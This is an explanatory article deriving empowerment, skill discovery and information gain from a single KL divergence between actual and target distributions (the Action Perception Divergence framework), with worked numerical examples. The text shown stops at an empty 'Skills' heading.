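# Deriving Empowerment and Information Gain from a Single Divergence Between Actual and Target Distributions

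## What are empowerment, information gain and divergence, and why derive them together?

In artificial intelligence and theoretical neuroscience, an agent is anything that receives input from an environment and acts on it, such as a robot, a game-playing program or an animal. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with agents, usually trains them on a reward, a number that measures how well a given task is going. An intrinsic objective is a score that needs no task, because the agent can compute it from its own experience. Two examples are empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over what it will sense next, and information gain, which measures how much it can expect to learn. Both come from information theory, the mathematics of communication, and several theories now derive them from another quantity in that field, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence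 between the distribution of what actually happens to an agent and a target distribution.

### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. If an input $x$ takes each of its values with probability $p(x)$, its entropy is

$$H(x) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x).$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely lamps has 2, and a lamp that is always on has none. (Papers on agents often use natural logarithms, whose unit, the nat, is about 1.44 bits.) The conditional entropy $H(x\mid z)$ is the uncertainty about $x$ that remains, on average, once $z$ is known. The difference between the two is the mutual information, the number of bits that one variable carries about the other:

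$$I(x;z) = H(x) - H(x\mid z) = H(z) - H(z\mid x).$$

It is the same in both directions, and it is zero only when the variables are independent.

The KL divergence compares two distributions over the same variable. It is the expected log ratio of one to the other, with the expectation under the first:

$$\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,\tau] = \mathrm{E}_p[\log p(x) - \log \tau(x)] = \mathrm{E}_p[-\log\tau(x)] - H(x).$$

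Suppose an agent lights lamps 1 and 2 equally often and never lights lamps 3 and 4, while the target $\tau$ gives all four the same probability. Lamps 1 and 2 each light twice as often as they would under the target, so the divergence is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. The order of the distributions matters, since swapping them makes the divergence infinite because the target gives positive probability to lamps that never light. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are equal. The right-hand form of the formula is the useful one for agents because it shows that the divergence falls when inputs become more probable under the target and when they become more varied.

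Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution $p(x,z)$ and the product $p(x)p(z)$, which would equal the joint if the variables were independent. This makes it less surprising that information terms appear inside a larger divergence, but it doesn't explain why an agent that minimises one divergence would end up maximising another.

### Empowerment and skill discovery

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, were looking for a utility function that could serve any organism. Death, they argued, gives far too little feedback to shape every behaviour, so animals may carry some local measure of how well placed they are. One of their models was the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players began to count mobility, the number of moves open to them. Counting moves is not quite enough, since two moves can have the same result and one move can have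 several. Shannon's theory of noisy channels deals with both complications. Klyubin and colleagues treated the agent's actions as the signal sent, its later input as the signal received and the world in between as the channel, and they defined empowerment as the channel's capacity:

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(a;x').$$

Here $a$ is an action, or a fixed sequence of $n$ actions, and $x'$ is the input after the last action. The maximum is over all probability distributions of $a$, so the quantity describes what the agent could do. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call it potential empowerment to distinguish it from the information that a policy in use transmits.

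Suppose an agent has four buttons, each of which lights a different lamp that it can see. If it presses all four equally often, the entropy of which lamp lights is 2 bits. Knowing the button removes all of that uncertainty, so the actions carry 2 bits about the input. No other way of pressing the buttons gives more, so the agent's empowerment is 2 bits. If buttons 1 and 2 both lit lamp 1 and buttons 3 and 4 both lit lamp 3, the agent would still have four actions but only two results, and its empowerment would be 1 bit. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) state in *Empowerment – An Introduction* that in any world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable inputs the agent can reach.

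Noise lowers empowerment. If each of the four original buttons lights its own lamp with probability 0.7 and each of the other three lamps with probability 0.1, about 1.36 bits of uncertainty about the lamp remain once the button is known, and empowerment drops to roughly 0.64 bits. If the lamps light at random regardless of which button the agent presses, they still have 2 bits of entropy, but empowerment is zero.

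Empowerment also depends on what counts as an input, so choosing an agent's sensors partly determines the result, as its surroundings do. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right, which counts as one action if only the page is considered but two if the reader's sensations are included. Similarly, an agent that can feel which button is under its finger regains the full 2 bits of empowerment with the paired wiring, though it has no more control over the lamps than before.

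Action sequences fixed in advance are a poor measure of control, because the agent cannot use new observations to correct errors. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) replaced them with options, which later work mostly calls skills. Each skill $z$ is a policy that reacts to inputs as it runs and eventually stops. Skill discovery means learning the skills by maximising $I(z;x_f)$, the mutual information between the skill's label and the state $x_f$ in which it ends. A set of skills scores well if the end states vary widely between skills but little within each one.

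Gregor and colleagues illustrate this with three skills. The first always leads to one state and the other two always lead to another, so the agent in effect has two skills. Choosing all three equally often yields 0.92 bits, because the agent reaches the shared end state two times in three. Choosing the first skill half the time yields the full 1 bit, however the agent divides the other half between the remaining two.

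### Information gain

Information gain is half a century older and comes from statistics. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, wanted to compare experiments whose purpose was knowledge and not a decision. The measure starts from a prior distribution over the unknown quantity and, as *Optimal experimental design* (2024) describes the criterion, takes the gain in Shannon information from prior to posterior, averaged over the results the experiment might produce. For an unknown $w$ and an action or experimental design $a$,

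$$\mathrm{IG}(a) = H(w) - \mathrm{E}_{p(x'\mid a)}\big[H(w\mid x',a)\big] = I(w;x'\mid a).$$

Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, point out that the same number can be read as how much being told $w$ is expected to reduce uncertainty about the next result. $w$ can be a model parameter, but it can also be the location of a function's highest point or a prediction about something else.

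The lamp example shows how much information gain differs from empowerment. Suppose the agent thinks its box is equally likely to have the separate wiring or the paired wiring. Button 1 lights lamp 1 in both cases, so pressing it gives no information about the wiring. Button 2 lights lamp 2 under the separate wiring and lamp 1 under the paired wiring, so pressing it once reveals the wiring and gains 1 bit. After that, no button has any information gain. Empowerment stays at 2 bits for the separate wiring or 1 bit for the paired wiring as long as the wiring doesn't change, however well the agent knows it.

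The average gain is never negative, but a particular result can leave the agent less certain than before. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure of the separate wiring, presses button 2, and has a sensor that confuses lamps 1 and 2 one time in ten. A report of lamp 1 brings the odds back to even and raises the entropy from 0.47 bits to 1. This happens 18 per cent of the time. The rest of the time the sensor reports lamp 2, which lowers the entropy enough that the average gain from the press is still about 0.21 bits.

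### Guessing the cause from the effect

Outside toy problems, none of these quantities is easy to compute. Mutual information can be written using either the probability of each input, averaged over all the actions the agent might have taken, or the probability of each action given the input that followed. A designer seldom knows either. Rainforth and colleagues explain that in experimental design, the obvious solution of running a second simulation inside every sample of the first is slow and gives biased estimates.

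Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, had a cheaper idea, which they tried out on image compression and on mobile-phone signals: guess the cause from the effect, and keep score. Start from $I(a;x') = H(a) - H(a\mid x')$. The entropy of the actions is no trouble, since the agent chooses them and knows the probabilities it uses. What is missing is $p(a\mid x')$, the true odds of each button given the lamp. Put in its place a model $q(a\mid x')$ that takes the lamp and assigns a probability to every button. Since a KL divergence cannot be negative, the model's average log-probability for the right button can at best equal what the true odds would give. Therefore

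$$I(a;x') \;\ge\; H(a) + \mathrm{E}[\log q(a\mid x')],$$

and the shortfall is exactly the average KL divergence between the true odds and the model's. This is the variational bound, or information bound. A better guesser raises it, and a perfect one makes it exact.

With the separate wiring and four equally likely buttons, a model that assigns probability 0.9 to the correct button gives a lower bound of $2 + \log_2 0.9$, or about 1.85 bits. A model that ignores the lamp and assigns 0.25 to every button gives a bound of 0 bits. A confidently wrong model that assigns 0.01 to the correct button gives −4.64 bits, which is valid but useless as a lower bound. With the paired wiring, the best model assigns 0.5 to each of the two possible buttons, and the bound equals the true value of 1 bit.

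Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, applied the bound to actions and later states. This use of the bound doesn't require knowing the environment's transition probabilities, because the agent can act, record what follows, train the guesser on the record, and take the average. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the practical reason for guessing backwards, from result to action. In a simple grid, only one move leads from a cell to a given neighbour, but any of four cells may come next, so the backward guess is much easier to learn. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, state that the bound yields a usable number only if the entropy of the guessed variable is known. Actions and skill labels meet this condition because the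 agent draws them itself.

The bound also turns directly into a reward. After each step the agent receives

$$\log q(a\mid x') - \log p(a),$$

which is high when the result gives away an action that was hard to predict beforehand. Gregor and colleagues train skills the same way, with the label $z$ in place of the action. The agent draws a skill, follows it to the end, and earns more the better a model can name the skill from where it stopped; with 30 equally likely skills, a correct and confident guess is worth close to $\log_2 30$, or 4.9 bits. Put an unknown $w$ in the same slot and the expression is an estimate of information gain, the log-odds after looking set against the log-odds before. One caution applies to all of these uses. A low score can mean that the agent has little control, or merely that the guesser is bad at its job, and the score alone does not show which.

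### Why look for a single quantity

By the time these rewards were in common use, researchers had already written perception and action as problems of KL minimisation, though separately. For perception the method is variational inference. The agent has a model $\tau(x,z)$ of how hidden causes $z$ produce inputs $x$, and it wants a belief $p(z\mid x)$ close to the model's posterior $\tau(z\mid x)$, which it usually cannot calculate. The divergence between them splits up:

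$$\mathrm{KL}[p(z\mid x)\,\|\,\tau(z\mid x)] = \mathrm{KL}[p(z\mid x)\,\|\,\tau(z)] - \mathrm{E}[\log\tau(x\mid z)] + \log\tau(x).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs, so the agent can drop it. The rest is computable and favors beliefs that stay close to the prior $\tau(z)$ while still accounting for the input.

For action the corresponding idea is KL control, which Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, trace to Emanuel Todorov's work of 2008 and to Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*. The designer turns the reward $r(x)$ into a target distribution, $\tau(x)\propto e^{r(x)}$, and the agent steers its inputs towards it:

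$$\mathrm{KL}[p(x)\,\|\,\tau(x)] = -\mathrm{E}[r(x)] - H(x) + \text{constant}.$$

Given a choice between lighting a lamp with a reward of $\ln 3$ and one with a reward of 0, such an agent lights the first three times in four, whereas an ordinary reward maximiser would light it every time. Kappen and colleagues showed that, for a class of control problems due to Todorov, finding the best controls becomes an inference problem, so approximate inference methods could handle cases too large for exact calculation. They used a block-stacking task and a cooperative game as examples.

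So the mathematics of perception and action had converged, but it did not yet cover exploration. Variational inference takes the inputs as given and does not select them. KL control, in the form above, has no hidden cause to learn about. Designers who wanted a curious or empowered agent added the bonus to the reward by hand, typically as $r + \beta I$, and tuned the weight $\beta$ until the behaviour looked right.

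The choice of weight $\beta$ can greatly change the agent's behaviour. In the example with four separately wired buttons, suppose lamp 1 gives a reward of 1, the other lamps give none, and the objective adds $\beta$ times the information that the agent's presses carry about the lamps. The best policy then presses button 1 on 40 per cent of occasions when $\beta = 1$ and on 99.7 per cent when $\beta = 0.1$. The definition of mutual information gives no reason to prefer either value.

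The choice of bonus was also unsettled. Gregor and colleagues hold that an agent can often control its environment well without understanding it, and that pursuing understanding may leave it with less control. Salge and colleagues regard empowerment as a complement to curiosity, since empowerment gives an agent that already has a lot of it no reason to explore. They are probably right that the two belong together, but anyone who combines them must decide how many bits of knowledge a bit of control is worth. Active inference, a theory of the brain developed by Karl Friston and others, had already combined preferred outcomes with information gain in a quantity called expected free energy.

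A derivation from a single quantity would determine which terms belong in the sum and, once the units of the reward are settled, fix their weights. Hafner and colleagues also wanted a recipe that would generate the known objectives and suggest new ones, because they observed that nobody knew how the existing objectives were related or which remained to be discovered. In a conceptual paper with no experiments, they proposed that perception and action both minimise a single KL divergence, taken over inputs and hidden variables together, and named the framework Action Perception Divergence (APD).

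## How can one divergence cover both perception and action?

APD sorts everything that varies in an agent's life into two groups. Inputs, written $x$, are whatever the agent senses from its first moment to its last. Latents, written $z$, are all the other variables, which may include guesses about hidden states, the parameters of a model, actions and skills. The actual distribution $p(x,z)$ is the joint distribution that the agent and its environment really produce. The agent controls part of it, such as its policy and its beliefs, and the environment fixes the rest. The target distribution $\tau(x,z)$ covers the same variables and describes how they should turn out. The agent adjusts whatever it controls so as to minimise the joint divergence,

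$$\mathrm{KL}[p(x,z)\,\|\,\tau(x,z)] = \mathrm{E}[-\log\tau(x,z)] - H(x,z).$$

All expectations are under the actual distribution, so the agent can estimate them from samples of its own experience. The right-hand side is KL control's trade-off between varied outcomes and outcomes that are probable under the target, extended to include latent variables. Hafner and colleagues summarise this as "optimize a function but don't be too confident". If the target is sharp enough, the entropy hardly matters and the agent becomes an ordinary maximiser.

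The smallest useful example has one input and one latent, each of them 0 or 1. In the actual distribution $z$ is a fair coin and $x$ equals $z$ with probability 0.9. In the target, both variables are again evenly split, but they agree with probability 0.8. The joint divergence is

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.8} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.2} = 0.053 \text{ bits}.$$

These numbers can describe either perception or action. In the perception case, $x$ is a lamp that is on half the time and $z$ is the agent's guess about a switch it cannot see. The agent's confidence that the switch matches the lamp is 0.9, which is too high for the target, and lowering it to 0.8 brings the divergence to zero. In the action case, $z$ is the agent's own setting of the switch, and the lamp matches it nine times in ten. The agent can choose how often to set the switch to on, but an even split is already the best choice,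 so the divergence stays at 0.053 bits unless the agent can change the wiring.

In the guessing case, $z$ is the agent's guess, not the switch's true position. APD has no separate symbol for the true value of a hidden cause. The environment affects the objective only through the inputs it produces.

### What perception changes and what action changes

The chain rule of probability divides the joint divergence into a part about inputs and a part about beliefs. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, write it as

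$$\mathrm{KL}[p(x,z)\,\|\,\tau(x,z)] = \mathrm{KL}[p(x)\,\|\,\tau(x)] + \mathrm{E}\,\mathrm{KL}[p(z\mid x)\,\|\,\tau(z\mid x)].$$

The agent can't change an input that has already arrived, so the input part of the divergence is constant. The agent can then only bring its belief $p(z\mid x)$ close to the posterior $\tau(z\mid x)$, which is variational inference. Future inputs, however, depend on the agent's policy. Suppose the lamp is on three quarters of the time and the target has it on half the time. The input part is then 0.19 bits. Changing beliefs can't reduce it, but an agent that can reach the switch can eliminate it. The agent can therefore reduce its divergence from a single target either by changing its beliefs to fit the world, which is perception, or by changing the world to fit its beliefs, which is action.

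Neither part of the joint divergence can be negative, so the total is an upper limit on the divergence between actual and preferred inputs. If an agent reduces the total to 0.1 bits, its inputs diverge from the preferred ones by at most 0.1 bits.

In this formula, the target's conditional $\tau(z\mid x)$ is the model the agent uses to infer the latents from its inputs, and its marginal $\tau(x)$ specifies which inputs the agent prefers. Once the model is complete, a designer cannot choose the preferences separately, because $\tau(x)$ is the model's probability for $x$ with the latents summed out. Treating probability as preference seems wrong at first, because someone who lives on a flood plain can expect a flood without wanting one.

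In APD, the target is the whole class of models the agent can entertain, not its current belief. What the agent learns is stored in a latent variable, the model parameters $w$, and shifts its belief $p(w\mid x)$. The preferred distribution $\tau(x)$ averages over all values of $w$, weighted by the prior, so learning doesn't change it. The prior therefore has to encode the agent's preferences, and a prior chosen because it makes learning easy may encode odd ones. The separation between learning and preferences is also less strict in practice. Many agents keep a single best estimate of $w$ instead of a distribution, and Hafner and colleagues write such an estimate into the target, as shorthand for a belief with all its weight on one value.

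### Two ways to find an information bound in the total

The chain rule can factor the actual distribution in one order and the target in the other. An information bound then appears. Write $p(x,z)$ as $p(x)\,p(z\mid x)$ and $\tau(x,z)$ as $\tau(z)\,\tau(x\mid z)$, and group the two factors that concern latents:

$$\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,\tau] = \underbrace{\mathrm{E}\,\mathrm{KL}[p(z\mid x)\,\|\,\tau(z)]}_{\text{latent preferences}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{E}[\log\tau(x\mid z) - \log p(x)]}_{\text{information bound}}.$$

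The latent term keeps the agent's beliefs close to the prior. The bound is Barber and Agakov's, with the target's conditional distribution used to predict the inputs from the latents. It is high when the latents predict the inputs well and the inputs are varied. If the agent works from a fixed set of data, it cannot change how varied the inputs are, so $\log p(x)$ drops out of the optimisation. This leaves variational free energy, the standard objective of variational inference. Hafner and colleagues point out that dropping this term changes the problem for an agent that chooses its inputs.

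Factor the two distributions the opposite way and the preferences fall on the inputs:

$$\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,\tau] = \underbrace{\mathrm{E}\,\mathrm{KL}[p(x\mid z)\,\|\,\tau(x)]}_{\text{control term}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{E}[\log\tau(z\mid x) - \log p(z)]}_{\text{information bound}}.$$

The control term resembles KL control, except that it compares the preferred inputs with the inputs that follow each value of $z$. The bound now compares the latent's probability after the inputs with its probability before them.

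In the binary example, the control term is the divergence between a 90/10 split and an even one, $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits. The information bound is $1 + 0.9\log_2 0.8 + 0.1\log_2 0.2 = 0.478$ bits. The difference is 0.053 bits, as it should be. In this example the true mutual information between $x$ and $z$ happens to equal the control term, so the two large terms nearly cancel in the sum. The bound falls short of the true mutual information by 0.053 bits, which is the divergence of the actual 90/10 odds from the target's 80/20. Millidge and colleagues call this shortfall the posterior divergence.

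### Expressive and factorised targets

Whether a bound of this kind is useful depends on the target. An expressive target represents some dependence between inputs and latents, for example through a model in which latents explain inputs, or a predictor that guesses the latent from the inputs. A factorised target treats the two as independent, so that $\tau(x,z) = \tau(x)\,\tau(z)$. The predictor is then useless, since its guess is the same for every input. Hafner and colleagues write on a poster for the paper that the agent minimises mutual information with a factorised target and maximises it with an expressive one.

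The factorised half of the claim follows from an identity. When the target is a product, the joint divergence is exactly

$$I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}[p(x)\,\|\,\tau(x)] + \mathrm{KL}[p(z)\,\|\,\tau(z)],$$

so every bit that the latents carry about the inputs adds a bit to the total. Replace the target in the binary example with one in which $x$ and $z$ are independent coins. The information bound falls to zero and the joint divergence rises from 0.053 to 0.531 bits. An agent that is guessing at the switch does best to ignore the lamp and guess at random, which brings the total to zero.

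If $z$ is an action, the agent does better to keep setting the switch at random, for a total of 0.531 bits, than to always choose the same position. Always choosing the same position would bring the mutual information to zero, but both variables would then be far from an even split, and the total would be 1.53 bits. An agent with a factorised target therefore reduces mutual information only when this doesn't increase the other terms by more.

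Maximum entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent earns reward while keeping its actions as random as it can, is the standard example of a factorised target, though the label fits only loosely. Hafner and colleagues define its target as the product of a reward factor, a prior over actions and the environment's own dynamics, under which inputs depend on actions. The information term is absent because the same dynamics also appear in the actual distribution and cancel. Independence in the target is therefore sufficient to remove the reward for information, but not necessary.

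With an expressive target, the information bound tightens as an agent learns how inputs and latents go together, so the agent can pursue information more accurately. However, minimising the joint divergence does not necessarily maximise information. In the binary example, the divergence is lowest when $x$ and $z$ agree 80 per cent of the time, as in the target. Above 80 per cent, the divergence rises even though the information bound keeps growing.

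### Separating the past from the future

An agent in the middle of its life has inputs behind it, $x_<$, and inputs ahead of it, $x_>$. The chain rule splits the joint divergence between them without any loss:

$$\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,\tau] = \mathrm{KL}[p(x_<,z)\,\|\,\tau(x_<,z)] + \mathrm{E}\,\mathrm{KL}[p(x_>\mid x_<,z)\,\|\,\tau(x_>\mid x_<,z)].$$

The past part has the form of the original objective, so it divides into latent preferences and an information bound as before. For the future part, Bayes' rule gives

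$$\tau(x_>\mid x_<,z) = \tau(x_>\mid x_<)\,\frac{\tau(z\mid x)}{\tau(z\mid x_<)},$$

which turns it into a control term minus the expected value of $\log\tau(z\mid x) - \log\tau(z\mid x_<)$. Everything up to this point is an equality.

The trouble is that $\tau(z\mid x_<)$ is the ideal conclusion from the past under the target, and the agent usually holds only an approximation to it, $p(z\mid x_<)$. To measure what the agent itself stands to learn, one has to start from the belief it really has. On average $\log p(z\mid x_<)$ is at least as large as $\log\tau(z\mid x_<)$, because the difference is a KL divergence. The substitution therefore makes the last term smaller and the total larger, and the equality becomes an inequality:

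$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,\tau] \;\le\;& \underbrace{\mathrm{E}\,\mathrm{KL}[p(z\mid x_<)\,\|\,\tau(z)] - \mathrm{E}[\log\tau(x_<\mid z) - \log p(x_<)]}_{\text{representation learning}}\\ &+ \underbrace{\mathrm{E}\,\mathrm{KL}[p(x_>\mid x_<,z)\,\|\,\tau(x_>\mid x_<)]}_{\text{control}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{E}[\log\tau(z\mid x) - \log p(z\mid x_<)]}_{\text{exploration}}.\end{aligned}$$

Hafner and colleagues reach the same result by splitting the information bound at the agent's current belief, and they regard it as one of their main contributions. The two terms for representation learning reward beliefs that are simple but still account for what the agent has seen. The control term steers future inputs towards the preferred ones. The exploration term rewards future inputs that will be informative about the latents, and it becomes information gain, empowerment or skill discovery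 depending on what the latents are. Actions and skills contribute only to the future terms, since the agent already knows its past ones.

The binary example shows how large the inequality can be. Let $x$ be the past input, with the agent 90 per cent confident where the target warrants 80. Add a future input that agrees with $z$ 80 per cent of the time in both distributions, whatever the earlier input was. In the order of the formula, the four terms are

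$$0.531 - 0.478 + 0.117 - 0.064 = 0.106 \text{ bits},$$

although the joint divergence is still 0.053. The extra 0.053 is the agent's overconfidence, which the four-term sum counts once under the past and again under the future. If the agent lowers its confidence to 80 per cent, both sides fall to zero.

Leaving $\tau(z\mid x_<)$ in the exploration term would keep the equality. In the example, however, the term would then be 0.117 bits, while the future input carries only 0.105 bits about $z$ beyond what the past input has given, so the term would no longer be a lower bound on what the agent can learn. Replacing $\tau(z\mid x_<)$ avoids this problem but turns the equality into an inequality, with a small gap if the agent's beliefs are nearly right.

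*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025) splits the divergence exactly into a past term and a future term by restricting the agent's beliefs. The model is a hidden Markov model, in which each hidden state depends on the one before and produces one input. The agent's belief treats states at different times as independent, and future inputs follow the model given the state. The divergence then equals the variational free energy of the inputs so far plus the divergence between predicted future states and the model's, starting from the present belief. No error is counted twice, because each hidden state lies either in the past or in the future. In APD, a latent variable such as a model parameter can be relevant to both the past and the future.

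Kenny's restriction prevents the belief from expressing that one state makes the next more likely, and Kenny remarks that a chain of conditional beliefs would arguably be better. For future inputs, the first distribution in Kenny's divergence contains the agent's predictions, whereas APD's actual distribution contains whatever the environment delivers.

The split also supports the paper's main practical advice. Every future input eventually becomes a past input. If an agent learns representations that are informative about past inputs but chooses actions only for reward, its objective for a given input changes when that input arrives. Hafner and colleagues conclude that any agent with learned representations should also explore to gain information about them, and that it should train its representation and policy together so that the representation helps it choose actions as well as reconstruct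 the past. The first conclusion follows if one wants a single objective at all times, but the derivation does not show that an agent with a changing objective will do worse at its task.

### Rewards inside the target

A target built only from a model contains no task. To add one, the designer multiplies the model, call it $m(x,z)$, by a reward factor:

$$\tau(x,z) \propto m(x,z)\,e^{r(x)}.$$

The product need not sum to 1. If its sum is $Z$, leaving it unnormalised shifts every value of the objective by $-\log Z$ but does not move the minimum, provided that the agent's choices do not affect $Z$. As Millidge and colleagues note, an agent that follows the gradient of the divergence does not need to know this constant. In the binary example, if the lamp has a reward of $\ln 3$ for being on ($x=1$), the four weights sum to 2. An agent that uses these weights without normalising them gets values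 that are 1 bit too low, and some are negative, which a true divergence cannot be.

According to Hafner and colleagues, the reward factor adds preferences for inputs without affecting the remaining variables. This holds only for the distribution of the latents given the inputs. The switch still matches the lamp with probability 0.8, but the lamp is now on with probability 0.75 under the target, which raises the probability that the switch is on from 0.5 to 0.65.

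The two information bounds, which had been equal, now also differ. With the same actual distribution as before, the joint divergence is now 0.260 bits. The bound based on predicting latents from inputs is still 0.478 bits, but the bound based on predicting inputs from latents has fallen to 0.339 bits. Both are valid lower bounds on the same 0.531 bits of mutual information. How much of a joint divergence counts as "information" therefore depends partly on which decomposition is used.

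The reward's effect also depends on the preferences already in the model. Suppose the model gives the lamp a one in four chance of being on, or odds of one to three. The reward multiplies these odds by three, which makes them even, so the agent is indifferent between on and off. A designer who wants the lamp on three quarters of the time must either know the model's marginal distribution and correct for it, or set $\tau(x)$ directly and take only $\tau(z\mid x)$ from the model.

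Millidge and colleagues use a target of the same kind, the agent's model times a separate "desire distribution" $d(x)$. The objective then separates neatly into

$$\mathrm{E}[\log p(z\mid x) - \log m(x,z)] + \mathrm{KL}[p(x)\,\|\,d(x)],$$

a variational free energy for perception plus a divergence for control. For the past they make the desire distribution uniform, as there is no use in having desires about what has already happened, and only perception remains. For the future both terms are active. The free energy still contains $-\log m(x,z)$, however, so a future input that the model finds improbable costs the agent something even if the desire distribution favours it.

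### Can a good enough model replace rewards?

Hafner and colleagues suggest leaving the reward out. They argue on their poster that minimising a joint divergence also brings the marginal distributions together, so the distribution of the agent's inputs approaches $\tau(x)$. When the target is a model with adjustable parameters, $\tau(x)$ measures how well the model class as a whole can account for the input sequence $x$. The agent therefore comes to see input sequences in proportion to how well it can learn to predict them. They call the resulting range of inputs the agent's niche, by analogy with ecology. A more flexible model assigns high probability to more sequences, which makes the niche larger, so an agent with a powerful world model might explore and master a wide range of situations without a task reward.

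A coin with an unknown bias illustrates the argument. The model class contains every bias from 0 to 1, with a uniform prior, and a lifetime consists of ten tosses. Averaged over the biases, the sequence of ten heads has probability $1/11$. A particular sequence with five heads and five tails has probability $1/2772$, 252 times smaller, because no bias makes it very likely. An agent that chose its coin only to make its inputs as probable as possible would take a two-headed or two-tailed coin, whose tosses it could predict.

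This is a version of the dark-room problem. *The Problems with Prediction* gives its naive form: if creatures act to minimise surprise, why don't they seek out places where there is nothing to sense? The essay treats it as a cluster of problems, including whether such theories can specify a niche for the organism other than the dark room.

Matching a distribution gives a different result from maximising a probability. An agent that picks a coin at random from all the biases gets every number of heads from zero to ten equally often, which reproduces $\tau(x)$ exactly. It does not confine itself to the most predictable coins, so to that extent the reply to the dark-room problem works.

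The example also shows two weak points. The 252 sequences with five heads are together exactly as probable as the single sequence of ten heads, so "in proportion to how well it can predict them" is true of individual sequences but not of kinds of situation. How much of its life the agent spends on an unpredictable coin, or on static on a screen, depends on how much weight the prior gives them. A designer who leaves out the reward therefore still chooses the agent's niche by choosing the prior. The second weak point is that $\tau(x)$ is a distribution over whole lifetimes, but an agent has only one lifetime. An agent that picks a coin at birth and keeps it matches the target perfectly, even though one in eleven such lifetimes is all heads.

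The paper has no experiments, so the niche argument remains a hypothesis, as Hafner and colleagues acknowledge. They propose to investigate it with artificial agents that have expressive world models, or by fitting the theory to the behaviour of natural agents. Hafner's later work on world models gives some indirect evidence. His agent DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft, which takes roughly 30,000 steps, with sparse rewards and a policy that keeps its actions somewhat random. He told the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL that he had expected this to require human data or a strong exploration objective, and that he knew of no exploration objective that would work out of the box in a world like Minecraft.

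Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned a much more powerful world model from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. Hafner told TalkRL that the team split the route to the diamond into about 20 tasks and used events annotated in the recordings to specify a reward for each. Neither agent is a test of APD, since neither uses its world model as the target of a joint divergence. But both still trained on task rewards, despite having the kind of expressive model recommended in the niche argument.

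## How do empowerment, skill discovery and information gain each come out?

Hafner and colleagues derive every objective they review by the same procedure. They list the latents an agent uses, write the actual distribution as a product of factors, choose a target over the same variables and expand the divergence. Since the divergence is an expected log ratio, the log of each factor has a plus sign if it comes from the actual distribution and a minus sign if it comes from the target. A factor that appears in both cancels, and much of the difference between objectives comes from which factors the designer lets cancel.

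If an agent has no latents and a deterministic policy, only its inputs vary, and the actual distribution is the product of $p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ over time steps. With preferences $\tau(x_t\mid x_{<t})\propto e^{r(x_t)}$, minimising the divergence is KL control, which maximises expected reward plus the entropy of the inputs. If the designer multiplies the preferences by $p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$, the entropy cancels and only the expected reward is left. Ordinary reward maximisation therefore counts as divergence minimisation, but only with a target that changes whenever the agent's behaviour does.

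### Actions with a factorised target

When an agent chooses its actions at random, with probabilities given by a policy $\pi$, the actions become latents:

$$p(x,a)=\prod_t p(x_t\mid x_{<t},a_{<t})\;\pi(a_t\mid x_{\le t},a_{<t}).$$

The environment fixes the first factor and the agent controls the second. The target for maximum entropy reinforcement learning is

$$\tau(x,a)\propto\prod_t e^{r(x_t)}\;p(x_t\mid x_{<t},a_{<t})\;\tau(a_t).$$

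The environment's factor cancels, and apart from a constant the divergence is

$$\sum_t \mathrm{E}\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi(a_t\mid x_{\le t},a_{<t})\,\|\,\tau(a_t)]-\mathrm{E}[r(x_t)].$$

The agent is rewarded for the task and penalized for departing from a prior over actions. With a uniform prior, the penalty is smallest when the actions are most random. This combination of reward and randomness is the objective of soft actor-critic, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The prior can also depend on past inputs and carry over habits from earlier tasks.

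The sum rewards neither mutual information between actions and inputs nor varied inputs. For example, suppose three buttons light lamp 1, a fourth lights lamp 2, and there is no task. The agent presses all four buttons equally often, so lamp 1 comes on three-quarters of the time.

### Actions with a target that predicts them

To obtain empowerment, Hafner and colleagues keep the same actual distribution and change the target to a reverse predictor, which guesses each action from the inputs before and after it:

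$$\tau(x,a)\propto\prod_t \tau(a_t\mid x_{1:T},a_{<t}),$$

where $T$ is the last time step. Preferences over inputs are uniform unless the designer adds a reward factor. The divergence becomes

$$\mathrm{E}\,\mathrm{KL}[p(x\mid a)\,\|\,\tau(x)]-\mathrm{E}[\log\tau(a\mid x)-\log p(a)].$$

The information bound on the right rewards actions that are hard to predict beforehand but easy to infer from the inputs that follow. With uniform preferences, the control term on the left equals a constant minus the entropy of the inputs given the actions. Hafner and colleagues describe this term as maximising input entropy, but it rewards only the entropy that the actions don't explain.

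The information term is called generalised empowerment because it relates all future actions to all future inputs. Earlier work related a sequence of $k$ actions only to the input that follows it. The two quantities can differ a lot. Suppose a button toggles a lamp, and at each of three steps the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to press it. The lamp's final state carries 1 bit about the three decisions, since it shows only whether the number of presses was odd or even. The whole sequence of lamp states carries 3 bits. Every further step adds a bit to the generalised quantity and none to the $k$-step one, so the generalised version fully counts influence that can't be recovered from the final input.

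Giving the reverse predictor fewer inputs produces the $k$-step version. The derivation still yields the information under the current policy, rather than the maximum over action distributions in Klyubin's definition. If the policy reacts to inputs, some of that information flows from inputs to actions.

### Skills

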